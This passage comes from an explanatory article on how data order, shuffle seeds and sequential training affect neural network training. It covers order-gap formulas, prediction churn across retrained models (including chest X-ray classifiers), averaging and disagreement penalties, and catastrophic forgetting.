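A longer test in the same paper shows what this can mean for a practical choice. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on two mixtures of mathematics and code (50/50 and 70/30) for 512 steps with AdamW. The method, LoRA, trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each mixture had 25 shuffle seeds, and the measure was the loss on held-out text:

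| Learning rate | Mean difference between mixtures | Standard deviation from order | Single-seed comparisons with the opposite sign | Seeds needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.0016 | 0.0011 | 16.5% | about 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.0008 | 0.0017 | 33.0% | about 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.0013 | 0.0042 | 43.7% | about 174 |

The last column follows from Sweeney's formula for the number of seeds n that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, if order causes a standard deviation of σ:

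n ≈ 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

At the highest learning rate, an engineer who tried each mixture once would pick the wrong one almost half the time. Even with 25 seeds per mixture, only the difference at the lowest learning rate is clearly distinguishable from zero. The differences in loss are tiny, so picking the wrong mixture would barely increase the loss. The test measures the total effect of order and does not isolate the part that comes from the optimizer's memory.

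### How well the formula describes a single pair of steps

The formula includes the product of a Hessian and a gradient. Calculating this product takes about twice as much computation as calculating a gradient and does not require storing the full Hessian, so researchers can test the formula on real networks.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, took language models that they had adapted with LoRA to a mixture of five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. From there, they took one plain gradient step on each of two tasks in both orders and expressed the order gap as a share of the total distance moved. The formula predicts that this share is ηκ, where

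κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖

Across seven models with 160 million to 7 billion parameters, the median ratio of the measured share to the predicted share was 1.002. In the middle of the tested range, 94% of 218 measurements were within 10% of the prediction. The formula and the actual steps used the same batches, so this result confirms the mathematics but does not show that the formula can predict the share in advance.

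The learning rate at which the order gap reached 10% of the distance moved ranged from 0.000017 to 0.05. Within a single model, it varied by a factor of up to 15 between pairs of tasks, so an owner can't rely on a general rule for how small the learning rate must be before order stops mattering. Three of the models were more sensitive to order when all the weights were trained instead of a LoRA adapter, with κ typically four times as high, and 60 times as high in one case.

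Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, made the same check on small image classifiers. At learning rates of 0.01 or less, the measured gap was within 1% of the prediction. At 0.1, the gap for one network was 12% smaller than predicted. Kwapong used smooth activation functions because the derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, an assumption that fails at the kinks of rectified linear units.

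### Predicting which order is better

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used the bracket to predict which of two orders gives a lower loss on a third dataset, E. Multiplying the order gap by the gradient of E's loss gives

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

If the result is negative, A should come first. In practice, Sweeney improved the approximation by evaluating g_E near the point where both orders end.

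For one step on each dataset, the prediction was correct in 82% to 92% of cases for four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and in 91% for an image generator. Guessing would be right half the time. A simpler method, based only on how well the gradients align, was correct in 77.5% of cases on Llama-3.2-1B. For the language models, Sweeney trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, which contain 1% to 2% of the parameters.

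The accuracy fell as training went on. These are the results of 1,020 trials with Llama-3.2-1B and plain gradient descent, with the prediction always calculated once, before the first step:

| Steps on each dataset | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% |
| 5 | 94.3% |
| 10 | 89.4% |
| 20 | 81.5% |
| 50 | 65.3% |

The accuracy fell more steeply in two other kinds of training. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to follow instructions, the accuracy fell from 98.1% after one step to 73.1% after 20. When the model learned from human preferences between answers, the accuracy fell from 98.9% to 72.2%.

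With AdamW, the same formula was correct in only 57.1% of 1,020 trials after 20 steps on each dataset. A version that accounted for Adam's memory of past gradients reached 59.6% after 10 steps. Both results are better than chance but of little practical use, and real fine-tuning often takes hundreds or thousands of steps. An owner choosing between two orders for training with AdamW still needs to try both.

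The bracket can also help reconstruct the training order afterwards. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) trained two versions of each of four language models, with one step on each of two datasets in opposite orders, and compared the difference between the two versions' weights with the bracket. This comparison identified which version had seen which dataset first in 92% of cases. Further training makes the order harder to recover.

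### Predictions on fresh data

A useful forecast has to work for batches that the engineer has not seen. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this on four more language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They calculated the bracket from one sample of examples, took one step on each task with a second sample, and measured the effect on the tasks with a third. They set the criteria for success in advance.

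The forecast failed. The researchers scaled the learning rate to the predicted order gap, but 73 of 120 combinations of model, seed and task pair required a value outside the permitted range, which made the overall test invalid under their own rules. In the remaining 47 combinations, the predicted and actual order gaps pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their median cosine was 0.043, against a criterion of 0.50, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When the same sample was used for both the bracket and the steps, the cosine was 0.9987. The bracket was far worse at forecasting how much the loss on each task would change than a prediction of no effect.

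This result and the high success rates in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* come from tests with different criteria. Sweeney counted only whether the prediction picked the right order, while Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also required it to give the right direction across millions of weights and the right size of the effect. Their adapters had also already learned all the tasks to some extent, so the remaining gradients were probably small compared with the random differences between samples of 60 examples.

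Some evidence suggests that part of the bracket carries over to new samples. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney used the bracket to find the 20 tokens whose predictions depended most on the order of two datasets. A bracket from entirely different batches gave mostly the same tokens. The overlap was at least 82% on three models, compared with 35% to 49% for random directions. Those datasets, such as legal and biomedical text, differ sharply. The bracket may therefore give a stable indication of which outputs are affected when the data change a lot, even though it can't predict the new weights.

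### The bracket as a warning of forgetting

Dherin conjectured that the bracket is linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on later data greatly reduces performance on earlier data. Kwapong tested this on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals). Each collection provided five tasks, each of which required telling two classes apart. A network learned task A, then task B in about 370 to 470 steps of plain gradient descent. Most networks had two hidden layers of 256 units.

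Training on B raised A's loss by almost the same amount as the difference in A's loss between the two orders, with a rank correlation of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this is nearly true by construction. When A comes last, the network ends near its best state for A, so the difference between the orders is the increase in A's loss caused by training on B last.

The harder question is whether the bracket can predict this damage early, without A's data. Kwapong stored a summary of A's gradient and its 20 strongest directions of curvature, then calculated the bracket during the first 20 steps on B. The comparison was with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that measures how far the weights have moved and gives more importance to those that mattered for A. The table shows the rank correlation of each signal with the eventual forgetting over 100 runs,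 where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Type of forgetting and dataset | Bracket | EWC penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, MNIST | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Slow, Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Slow, CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Fast, MNIST | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Fast, Fashion-MNIST | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Fast, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

Forgetting was slow when each task had its own outputs and fast when all tasks shared the same two outputs. In the fast cases, the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described A's loss. The table's CIFAR-10 results come from networks that received features from a larger, already trained network and learned task A to 97% accuracy. A small network that worked directly on the pixels reached only 78%, and the bracket failed for it, with a correlation of −0.12 in the slow-forgetting case. A's gradient was still large when training on A ended, so much of the forgetting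 came from the weights moving up the slope of A's loss, which the bracket does not measure.

Slow forgetting lowered accuracy by only about 1% on average, so the bracket worked best where forgetting did the least harm. It also ranks runs without predicting how much accuracy each will lose. When networks learned all five tasks in sequence, its correlation with slow forgetting fell to between 0.27 and 0.68, and on two of the three datasets, using the same stored summary to estimate the rise in A's loss directly worked better. Kwapong did not test momentum or Adam, which would need a modified bracket.

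## Retraining on the same data in a different order

The order-gap formula covers only a few training steps. To measure the effect of order over a full training run, an owner has to train several networks on the same data with different shuffle seeds and compare their answers case by case.

### Designing the test

The tester starts every run from the same saved initial weights. The data, settings, software and hardware stay the same, and a deterministic mode makes the arithmetic repeatable. Only the shuffle seed changes. A new order also changes which examples share a batch, so the test measures the combined effect of order and batch composition.

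Augmentation, the random cropping or mirroring of training images, can distort a comparison between data orders. If the training program draws random numbers for the alterations in sequence, a new order gives each image different alterations, even when augmentation has its own fixed seed. The tester can prevent this by computing each alteration from the image's number and the epoch.

Before varying the shuffle seed, the tester trains two networks with the same seed and compares their weight files. If the files differ by even one bit, something other than the data order is varying and may also change the networks' predictions.

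The tester then runs all the networks on the same stored inputs and reports each network's accuracy, the churn averaged over all pairs (45 pairs for ten networks), and, for numerical outputs, the standard deviation for each input. Measuring churn doesn't require correct answers, so the tester can use unlabeled inputs from actual service. With churn near 10% and 2,000 inputs, the estimate from one pair is accurate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

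### Fifty networks for the same chest X-rays

In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) reproduced CheXNet, a network that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, from a chest X-ray. They started with a DenseNet-121 network already trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned 50 copies of it on the same 78,468 X-rays with the same settings. The researchers report that the runs differed only in the order and batching of the X-rays. They then applied all 50 networks to 22,433 other X-rays.

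They measured overall performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network 1. To measure how much the results for one X-ray varied, they converted each estimated probability to a percentile among all estimates for that finding, and took the difference between the highest and lowest of the 50. The table shows five of the findings:

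| Finding | Average AUC | Width of the range containing about 95% of AUCs | Average spread for one X-ray, in percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.883 | 0.004 | 30.9 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.873 | 0.012 | 46.5 |
| Mass | 0.837 | 0.015 | 49.3 |
| Pneumonia | 0.760 | 0.023 | 45.1 |
| Hernia | 0.911 | 0.067 | 49.4 |

Across all 14 findings, the average spread was 43.0 percentile points. For one X-ray, the estimated risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th percentile, an unremarkable result, to the 95th. The highest of the 50 probabilities for an X-ray was typically almost 12 times the lowest. The AUC still hardly changed for most findings, because opposite changes in different patients' scores largely cancel over thousands of X-rays. It varied most for hernia, which only 42 of the test X-rays showed.

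A spread over 50 networks is much larger than the difference an owner should expect from one retraining. If the percentiles for an X-ray vary roughly normally, a spread of 43 points over 50 networks means that two of them differ by about 11 points on average. Some of the spread may also come from networks that give all X-rays slightly higher probabilities, which would not change how each network ranks patients. In the pneumonia example, Zech and colleagues ranked each estimate against the pooled estimates of all 50 networks, so such a shift would count as variation. They did not set thresholds for a diagnosis, so they did not report a churn rate. They also do not mention fixing the GPU's arithmetic, and later work showed that variation in this arithmetic is enough to produce a different network.

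Averaging the networks' probabilities made the estimates much steadier. The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.543 for single networks. It fell to 0.169 when Zech and colleagues divided the 50 networks into five groups of ten and averaged the probabilities within each group. The square-root rule that applies to averaging captures predicts 0.172, which is 0.543 divided by the square root of ten.

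### Changing one weight by one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared order with other sources of randomness. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, varying one source at a time and training 100 networks for each. Accuracy was about 90% throughout:

| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn |
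|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the GPU library | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by one bit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The last row shows the effect of changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, this made the accuracies differ by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the accuracies were almost equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

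Training amplifies such tiny differences only in networks with at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear models, whose loss has only one minimum, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions. Even networks that trained identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before starting to differ varied almost as much as networks that differed from the beginning.

The one-bit experiment makes it hard to attribute churn to order in particular. If two networks differ only in their shuffle seed and disagree on 10.6% of images, the new order caused the disagreement, because the networks would otherwise have been identical. But churn is just as high when the order is fixed and the starting weights vary, as the first row of the table shows. Fixing the order therefore reduces churn only if the engineer also fixes everything else, down to the last bit. For the same reason, the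 size of the order gap after a few steps is a poor predictor of churn after 500 epochs.

Training on MNIST's handwritten digits was less sensitive, with a one-bit change causing 0.30% churn, compared with 0.56% when every source of randomness varied. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

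### Order compared with starting weights

Studies that separate the effects of starting weights and data order have reached different conclusions about which matters more. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) trained networks for five tasks, including image classification and sentence analysis, with 200 seeds for each source of randomness. Resampling the training data changed the test results most. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. Jordan cites this paper as evidence that order has the larger effect, but Bouthillier and colleagues describe the two as "on par".

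Jordan also cites two studies of churn in which starting weights mattered more than order. One used a learning rate below the optimum. In the other, fixing the starting weights reduced churn, but fixing the order had no effect.

In a recent test of image generators, data order also caused less variation than starting weights. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained generators that turn random noise into pictures. They scored them by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. Varying only the order produced 51% of the standard deviation seen when everything varied, compared with 67% for starting weights alone and 77% for the random noise that this kind of training adds at every step. The percentages overlap because, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, each source can produce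 some of the same variation.

Dufour and colleagues' control experiment contrasts with the one-bit result. They trained 24 generators with every seed fixed, so that only rounding on the GPUs differed. The networks' weights drifted apart by 5% to 6% of their total length, but the standard deviation of their FID scores was only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. Rounding therefore mattered far less than the shuffle seed. One possible reason is that the FID describes a whole set of pictures, and individual pictures, which they did not compare, might have differed more.

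These studies used different tasks, learning rates and measures, and two measured overall scores instead of churn. A model's owner therefore cannot assume that keeping just the order or just the starting weights the same will make retraining more repeatable, but can measure how much the answers will change by running a test that varies both.

### Lucky seeds and new data

In an earlier title for the paper, Jordan called the variation between training runs "harmless and inevitable". The claim is based on 60,000 training runs of a small classifier on CIFAR-10, with only the seed changing. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 points. An engineer who tried many seeds could therefore find a network with over 95% accuracy and appear to have cut errors by a tenth.

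Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to see whether this advantage was real. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The network with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing a seed for its high test score therefore amounts to fitting the network to that particular test set.

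The explanation is that the networks' errors on different images are nearly independent. Let ε be the share of networks that get a particular image wrong. If the errors are independent, the variance of the accuracy on n test images is

variance of test accuracy = (average of ε(1 − ε)) / n

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in quality between networks. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited test set, the standard deviation would be 0.033 points, so about 95% of the networks would lie within 0.07 points of the average.

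An owner who wants to know the error rate therefore needs only one training run, provided that the test set is large. Retraining in the hope of getting a better network is pointless.

### The same error rate with different patients

The errors that cancel in the accuracy still affect individual cases. Two networks differ on whether they get an image right with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which gives

share of images right in one network and wrong in the other = 2 × average of ε(1 − ε)

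The share of test images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong is 2n times the variance of the test accuracy, where n is the number of test images. For Jordan's networks, this is 2 × 10,000 × 0.00145², or about 4.2%. Two networks would therefore differ in this way on about 420 of the 10,000 test images, while their total numbers of errors typically differed by only about 20. A larger test set makes accuracy vary less between training runs but does not reduce the 4.2%.

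Jordan also derived a shortcut for problems with two possible answers. It relies on the networks being calibrated as a group. For example, of the images that 30% to 40% of the networks label "cat", 30% to 40% must be cats. The variance of the test accuracy is then approximately the error rate divided by 2n, so the formula above gives a churn approximately equal to the error rate. If a screening network is wrong for 5% of patients, retraining it would change the result for about 5% of patients and leave the error rate at 5%.

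Churn matches the error rate less closely when there are more than two possible answers. Summers and Dinneen measured 10.6% churn at an error rate of 10%, but 20.7% churn at an error rate of 28.1% for a larger classifier on ImageNet.

Jordan's claim about how many cases a network gets wrong is compatible with Zech and colleagues' warning about individual patients, because changing the seed can greatly alter which patients get which result while hardly affecting the number of errors. Zech and colleagues argue that an algorithm that treats identical patients differently conflicts with justice, one of three principles that guide medical research ethics, and could leave a patient's care to "a multi-dimensional coin flip".

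They also point out that doctors are inconsistent, citing a hospital study in which radiologists disagreed with colleagues on 30% of abdominal CT scans and with their own earlier readings on 25%. A deployed network at least gives the same result for the same stored image. But if a hospital retrains its network between a patient's first X-ray and the follow-up, a change in the estimated risk may come from the new seed rather than the patient's lungs. The hospital could detect this by running the first X-ray through the new network.

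### When the seed changes the error rate

Jordan found two situations in which networks trained with different seeds do differ in real quality. One is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation of the true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model, BERT-base, and 2.08 points for BERT-large. The test accuracy of individual BERT-large runs could differ by more than 15 points. With a model like BERT-large, trying several seeds and keeping the one that does best on separate validation data can therefore produce a better model.

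The other situation is when the test data differ from the training data. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same categories. Among 50 such networks, at least two would typically differ by more than a point on drawings, even though all 50 were almost equally accurate on photographs. Jordan doesn't know why. Networks that look interchangeable on the original test set may differ in accuracy when they are used with cameras or patients unlike those in the training data.

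Training settings also affect how much accuracy varies between runs. After only four epochs, the standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 networks' true accuracy was 0.52 points. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the variance of true accuracy about fivefold, although the standard deviation of test-set accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points. Removing augmentation led to 3.5 times as much variance as removing enough training data to lower accuracy by the same amount.

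A system's owner can check for real differences between the networks by comparing the measured variance in test accuracy with the variance expected if errors were independent. But ten networks give such an uncertain estimate of the standard deviation that the check detects only large differences, such as those seen with BERT-large. The test data must also come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

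### Language models trained from scratch

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied seeds in the initial training of language models, which costs much more than fine-tuning. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. Every run processed about 300 billion tokens from the same collection of documents. The seed changed both the starting weights and the composition of the batches.

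For a given model size, nearly all seeds gave similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. But on two science tests, agreement between the answers of models with different seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If answers are spread evenly over four options, two such models would give the same answer on 62.5% of questions, a churn of 37.5%. These small models get many questions wrong, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

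Low churn alone does not show that a model is good. Agreement was higher early in training, with a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, when the models had learned little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started with the same wrong answers.

In two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters, the loss rose suddenly during training, and the final accuracy was lower than in the other runs. Statistics of the weights revealed the problem long before the accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 steps to predict the final accuracy reliably, and stopping a bad run that late would save little computation.

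*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much different kinds of text move a model toward its final weights. It uses versions of the 160-million-parameter model that vary the data order and the starting weights separately. Literature contributed more early in training, and science and technology more later. This pattern was broadly the same across orders and starting weights. Like accuracy, this average can stay the same while individual answers change.

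All these models are tiny by current standards. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds, but the models' intermediate versions are not public. Nobody outside the companies that train the largest models can repeat that training, so there is no direct evidence of how much a new seed would change these models' answers.

### Generators and models retrained on new samples

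Larger models are not necessarily more repeatable. Dufour and colleagues trained image generators of four sizes with about 20 to 25 seeds each. The standard deviation of the FID scores stayed between 0.74% and 2.06% of the average score at every size and training stage they measured. They advise treating any difference in FID below about 2% as inconclusive.

A lucky seed had a more lasting benefit in these generators than in Jordan's classifiers. For one size of generator, Dufour and colleagues scored each of 25 networks ten times, using newly generated pictures each time. The standard deviation was 0.14 among scores for the same network and 0.44 among the networks' average scores. So the differences between networks persisted in new pictures, though all the scores used the same reference photographs. For the largest generator, the network with the luckiest seed reached a score after one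 million training steps that the network with the unluckiest seed reached only after two million.

Most real retraining also involves new data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* simulated this on nine chemistry datasets by training each network on a bootstrap sample (a random sample of the training data drawn with replacement). Two networks trained on different bootstrap samples differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the molecules. In a laboratory that synthesizes the most promising candidates, retraining would change which molecules chemists make. These figures do not isolate the effect of order, because two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original examples.

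### Fixing the seed

Fixing every random seed and the arithmetic makes a training run repeatable. Repeatability helps engineers find faults and lets an auditor confirm that a network came from the stated data and program. Summers and Dinneen estimate that the deterministic mode of the GPU library they used slows training by about 15%.

Fixing the seed makes the network's answers repeatable but no less arbitrary. If 60 out of 100 seeds would give a patient a positive result and 40 a negative one, fixing the seed repeats whichever result that seed gives. The results may also stop repeating when the data change. Adding a single X-ray generally reorders all the others, even with the same seed, and training can amplify the difference.

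Comparing two training methods with a single seed can also make the worse one look better, as in Sweeney's test of two data mixtures. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible in such comparisons.

### Averaging networks

Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces the part of the variation that differs between them. Summers and Dinneen measured the churn between two separately trained averages on CIFAR-10:

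| Method | Training cost | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 10.7% |
| Average of 2 networks | 2 | 6.9% |
| Average of 5 networks | 5 | 4.1% |
| Average of 10 networks | 10 | 2.9% |
| Average of 20 networks | 20 | 2.0% |
| Average of 5 snapshots from one run | 1 | 6.1% |
| Single network, average over altered copies of the image | 1 | 6.9% |
| Snapshots and altered copies together | 1 | 4.6% |

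Churn falls slightly faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of networks averaged, so the first few networks reduce it most. Averaging ten networks takes ten times the computation of using one, both in training and for every answer. Even then, about one image in 35 gets a different label when the owner replaces all ten with newly trained networks.

The snapshot method avoids the extra training. It lowers the learning rate to zero five times during a single run, saves the network each time, and averages the outputs of the five saved networks. Averaging over altered copies uses a single network, which processes mirrored and cropped versions of each image. Both methods still multiply the computation needed for each prediction, and the benefit depends on the task. For a larger classifier on ImageNet, snapshots reduced churn from 20.7% to 14.4%, but they made almost no difference on MNIST.

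As with repeated captures, averaging does not remove variation that all the networks share. In the chemistry experiments, averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap did not reliably reduce churn, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout or averaging the weights from different stages of one run. These methods changed churn by −22.3% to +12.5% compared with a single ordinary network. Each average still depended on one sample of the data. When the five networks were each trained on a different bootstrap, a method called bagging, churn fell by 40% to 54% with no loss of accuracy. The square-root rule predicts a 55% reduction.

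An owner should therefore vary whatever will change at the next retraining. Training networks with different seeds is enough if only the seed will change, but if the data will change too, they should also be trained on different samples of the data.

### Penalizing disagreement

Another approach is to train two networks together and penalize them when their predictions differ. The chemistry paper proposes a version of this in which each network has its own bootstrap. The loss is

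L = L_A + L_B + λD

where L_A and L_B are the two networks' ordinary losses, D measures the difference between their predicted probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In service, the system averages the two networks' predictions. On a dataset of molecules that may block an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, churn fell from 16.1% to 5.7%. For the same computation as bagging with two networks, the penalty typically reduced churn by a further 45%. It did better on seven of eight other datasets and about equally well on the smallest.

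Too strong a penalty can harm accuracy, because two networks can agree perfectly by giving every molecule the same label. The researchers therefore used one dataset to choose the largest λ that kept accuracy within two points of ordinary training, then used the same value for the other datasets. Someone who can't give up that much accuracy might choose a smaller λ. Any report of reduced churn should also state the accuracy.

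In distillation, engineers train a single network to reproduce the average predictions of several. Using one network in service saves computation, but the owner still has to train the original networks first, and the new network adds some random variation of its own. Engineers can also train a new version to imitate the network already in service. This keeps its predictions closer to the old version's, but it may also copy the old version's mistakes.

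Owners who lack the resources to run any of these methods in service can still find unstable cases with one extra training run, as described earlier. In the chemistry experiments, reviewing the 30% of molecules on which the original and extra networks differed most would have caught 58% to 100% of the molecules whose labels changed on retraining, depending on the dataset.

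## New data arriving in sequence and catastrophic forgetting

When a training program reshuffles its data every epoch, each example comes back within two epochs whatever the shuffle seed, so the network can relearn what it lost while training on other examples. Many updates to deployed systems, however, train the network on new data without the old. A hospital with a new scanner may train its network only on the new scanner's images because it had to delete the old ones, and a company that fine-tunes a language model usually has no access to the original training data. The same thing happens in the two-parabola example when all the steps on A come before all the steps on B.

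Training a network on a sequence of datasets can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on the old data. Researchers in continual learning, the field that studies this forgetting, call each dataset a task, even if all the datasets pose the same kind of problem.

### How new data overwrite old answers

A network has no separate storage for each task. The same weights help compute the scores for every input, so a change that improves the answers on task B also alters the answers on task A. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses, one step on B changes A's loss by approximately

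−η g_A · g_B

The step helps A if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite ones.

When a batch contains data from both A and B, the update includes the gradients of both losses. If a change in the weights raises A's loss, g_A grows and pushes them back, and training settles where the two gradients balance. Without A's data, the update leaves out g_A, however large it becomes, so the weights keep moving until B's loss is low.

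At the end of training on A, g_A is close to zero, so the first step on B barely raises A's loss. The loss then rises roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved. In the two-parabola example, with A fully learned, it reaches 0.005 after one step on B, 0.21 after ten and 0.49 after 50. An engineer who tests A only after the first few steps may therefore wrongly conclude that the update is safe.

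More new data means more training steps and often more forgetting. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) trained a small network on six tasks in sequence, showing it each example once. All the tasks used images of handwritten digits, but each task rearranged the pixels differently. The final accuracy averaged over the six tasks was 72.5% with 1,500 examples per task, but 57.9% with 5,000.

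Forgetting often appears first in the output layer. For each training example, gradient descent raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the other scores in proportion to the probability the network gives each answer. Suppose a network has learned to recognize cats and dogs and now trains only on lorries and ships. "Cat" is now always wrong, so every step lowers its score. Part of that score is a constant that the network adds for every image, so the score falls for images of cats too. After enough steps, the network labels a photograph of a cat "lorry", even if its earlier layers still distinguish cats from dogs perfectly.

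Tasks that share outputs can conflict more directly. If the first output means "cat" in one task and "lorry" in the next, training on the second task can change which features activate that output. This fits Kwapong's finding that small networks forgot quickly when all tasks used the same two outputs and slowly when each task had its own.

### The first demonstration

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in their 1989 paper *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They taught a small network the 17 single-digit additions that include a 1, such as 1 + 6 and 4 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 additions that include a 2. The network learned the new sums easily, but its answers to the old ones deteriorated after a single pass through the new set. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both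 sets, got worse at first.

McCloskey and Cohen also used a network to simulate a memory experiment in which people learn a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same first words. People gradually forget part of the first list, whereas the network lost nearly all of it. The word "catastrophic" refers to this contrast with human forgetting. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate did not solve the problem.

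### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, a tester evaluates the network on every task after each stage of training. The following figures are invented for illustration. Each task is a choice between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Order | After training on | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| | B | 75% | 94% | 55% |
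| | C | 65% | 80% | 96% |
| C, B, A | C | 50% | 52% | 96% |
| | B | 54% | 93% | 90% |
| | A | 95% | 89% | 86% |

The forgetting of a task is its highest accuracy at any earlier stage minus its final accuracy:

forgetting of task j = max(accuracy on j at earlier stages) − final accuracy on j

In the first order, the network loses 30 points of accuracy on A and 14 on B, for an average forgetting of 22 points. In the second, it loses 10 points on C and 4 on B, for an average of 7. These averages exclude the last task because the network has had no chance to forget it. Final accuracy, averaged over all three tasks, is 80.3% in the first order and 90% in the second.

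Backward transfer, a related measure, is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy right after the network learned that task, averaged over all tasks but the last. Here it is −22 and −7 points. A positive value means later training improved accuracy on the earlier tasks.

In *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026) divided handwritten digits into five tasks and trained a network on them in two orders, 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 5, 2, 3, 4. The final average accuracy was 94.0% with the first order and 91.6% with the second. Average forgetting, calculated with the formula above, was 3.3 points and 6.3 points respectively. Each order was run only once, so these differences could also come from random variation between runs.

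### Testing all 120 orders

Nag and colleagues also trained networks in all 120 possible orders of five digit tasks: 0 against 1, 2 against 3, and so on. All the tasks shared two outputs, and the network did not learn which task a test image came from. The researchers compared seven methods designed to reduce forgetting, most of which store a few old examples:

| Method | Mean final accuracy | Standard deviation across orders (points) |
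|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 93.2% | 4.8 |
| Experience replay | 89.3% | 5.5 |
| DualNet | 89.2% | 9.0 |
| Strong experience replay | 88.5% | 5.6 |
| Spectral regularizer | 88.0% | 7.5 |
| Dark experience replay | 86.5% | 4.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 79.3% | 9.8 |

If the results are roughly normally distributed, two random orders typically differ by about 6 points with strong experience replay and 11 with elastic weight consolidation. Comparing these methods in only one order could therefore easily rank them wrongly. The standard deviations also include ordinary variation between runs, so they overstate the effect of order by an unknown amount.

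The forgetting figures from this experiment are less reliable. Nag and colleagues report an average forgetting of 32 points for strong experience replay. By their own formula, four of the five tasks would have lost an average of 32 points each, so the average accuracy could be at most 74.4%, but they report 88.5%. The results for the other six methods have the same contradiction, so the forgetting values probably measure something other than what the formula defines.

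In a separate test with 50 random orders, the same researchers compared four methods on images, text, graphs and synthetic curves. The results varied by between 2% and 22%, depending on the method and the kind of data.

### Does the best method stay the best?

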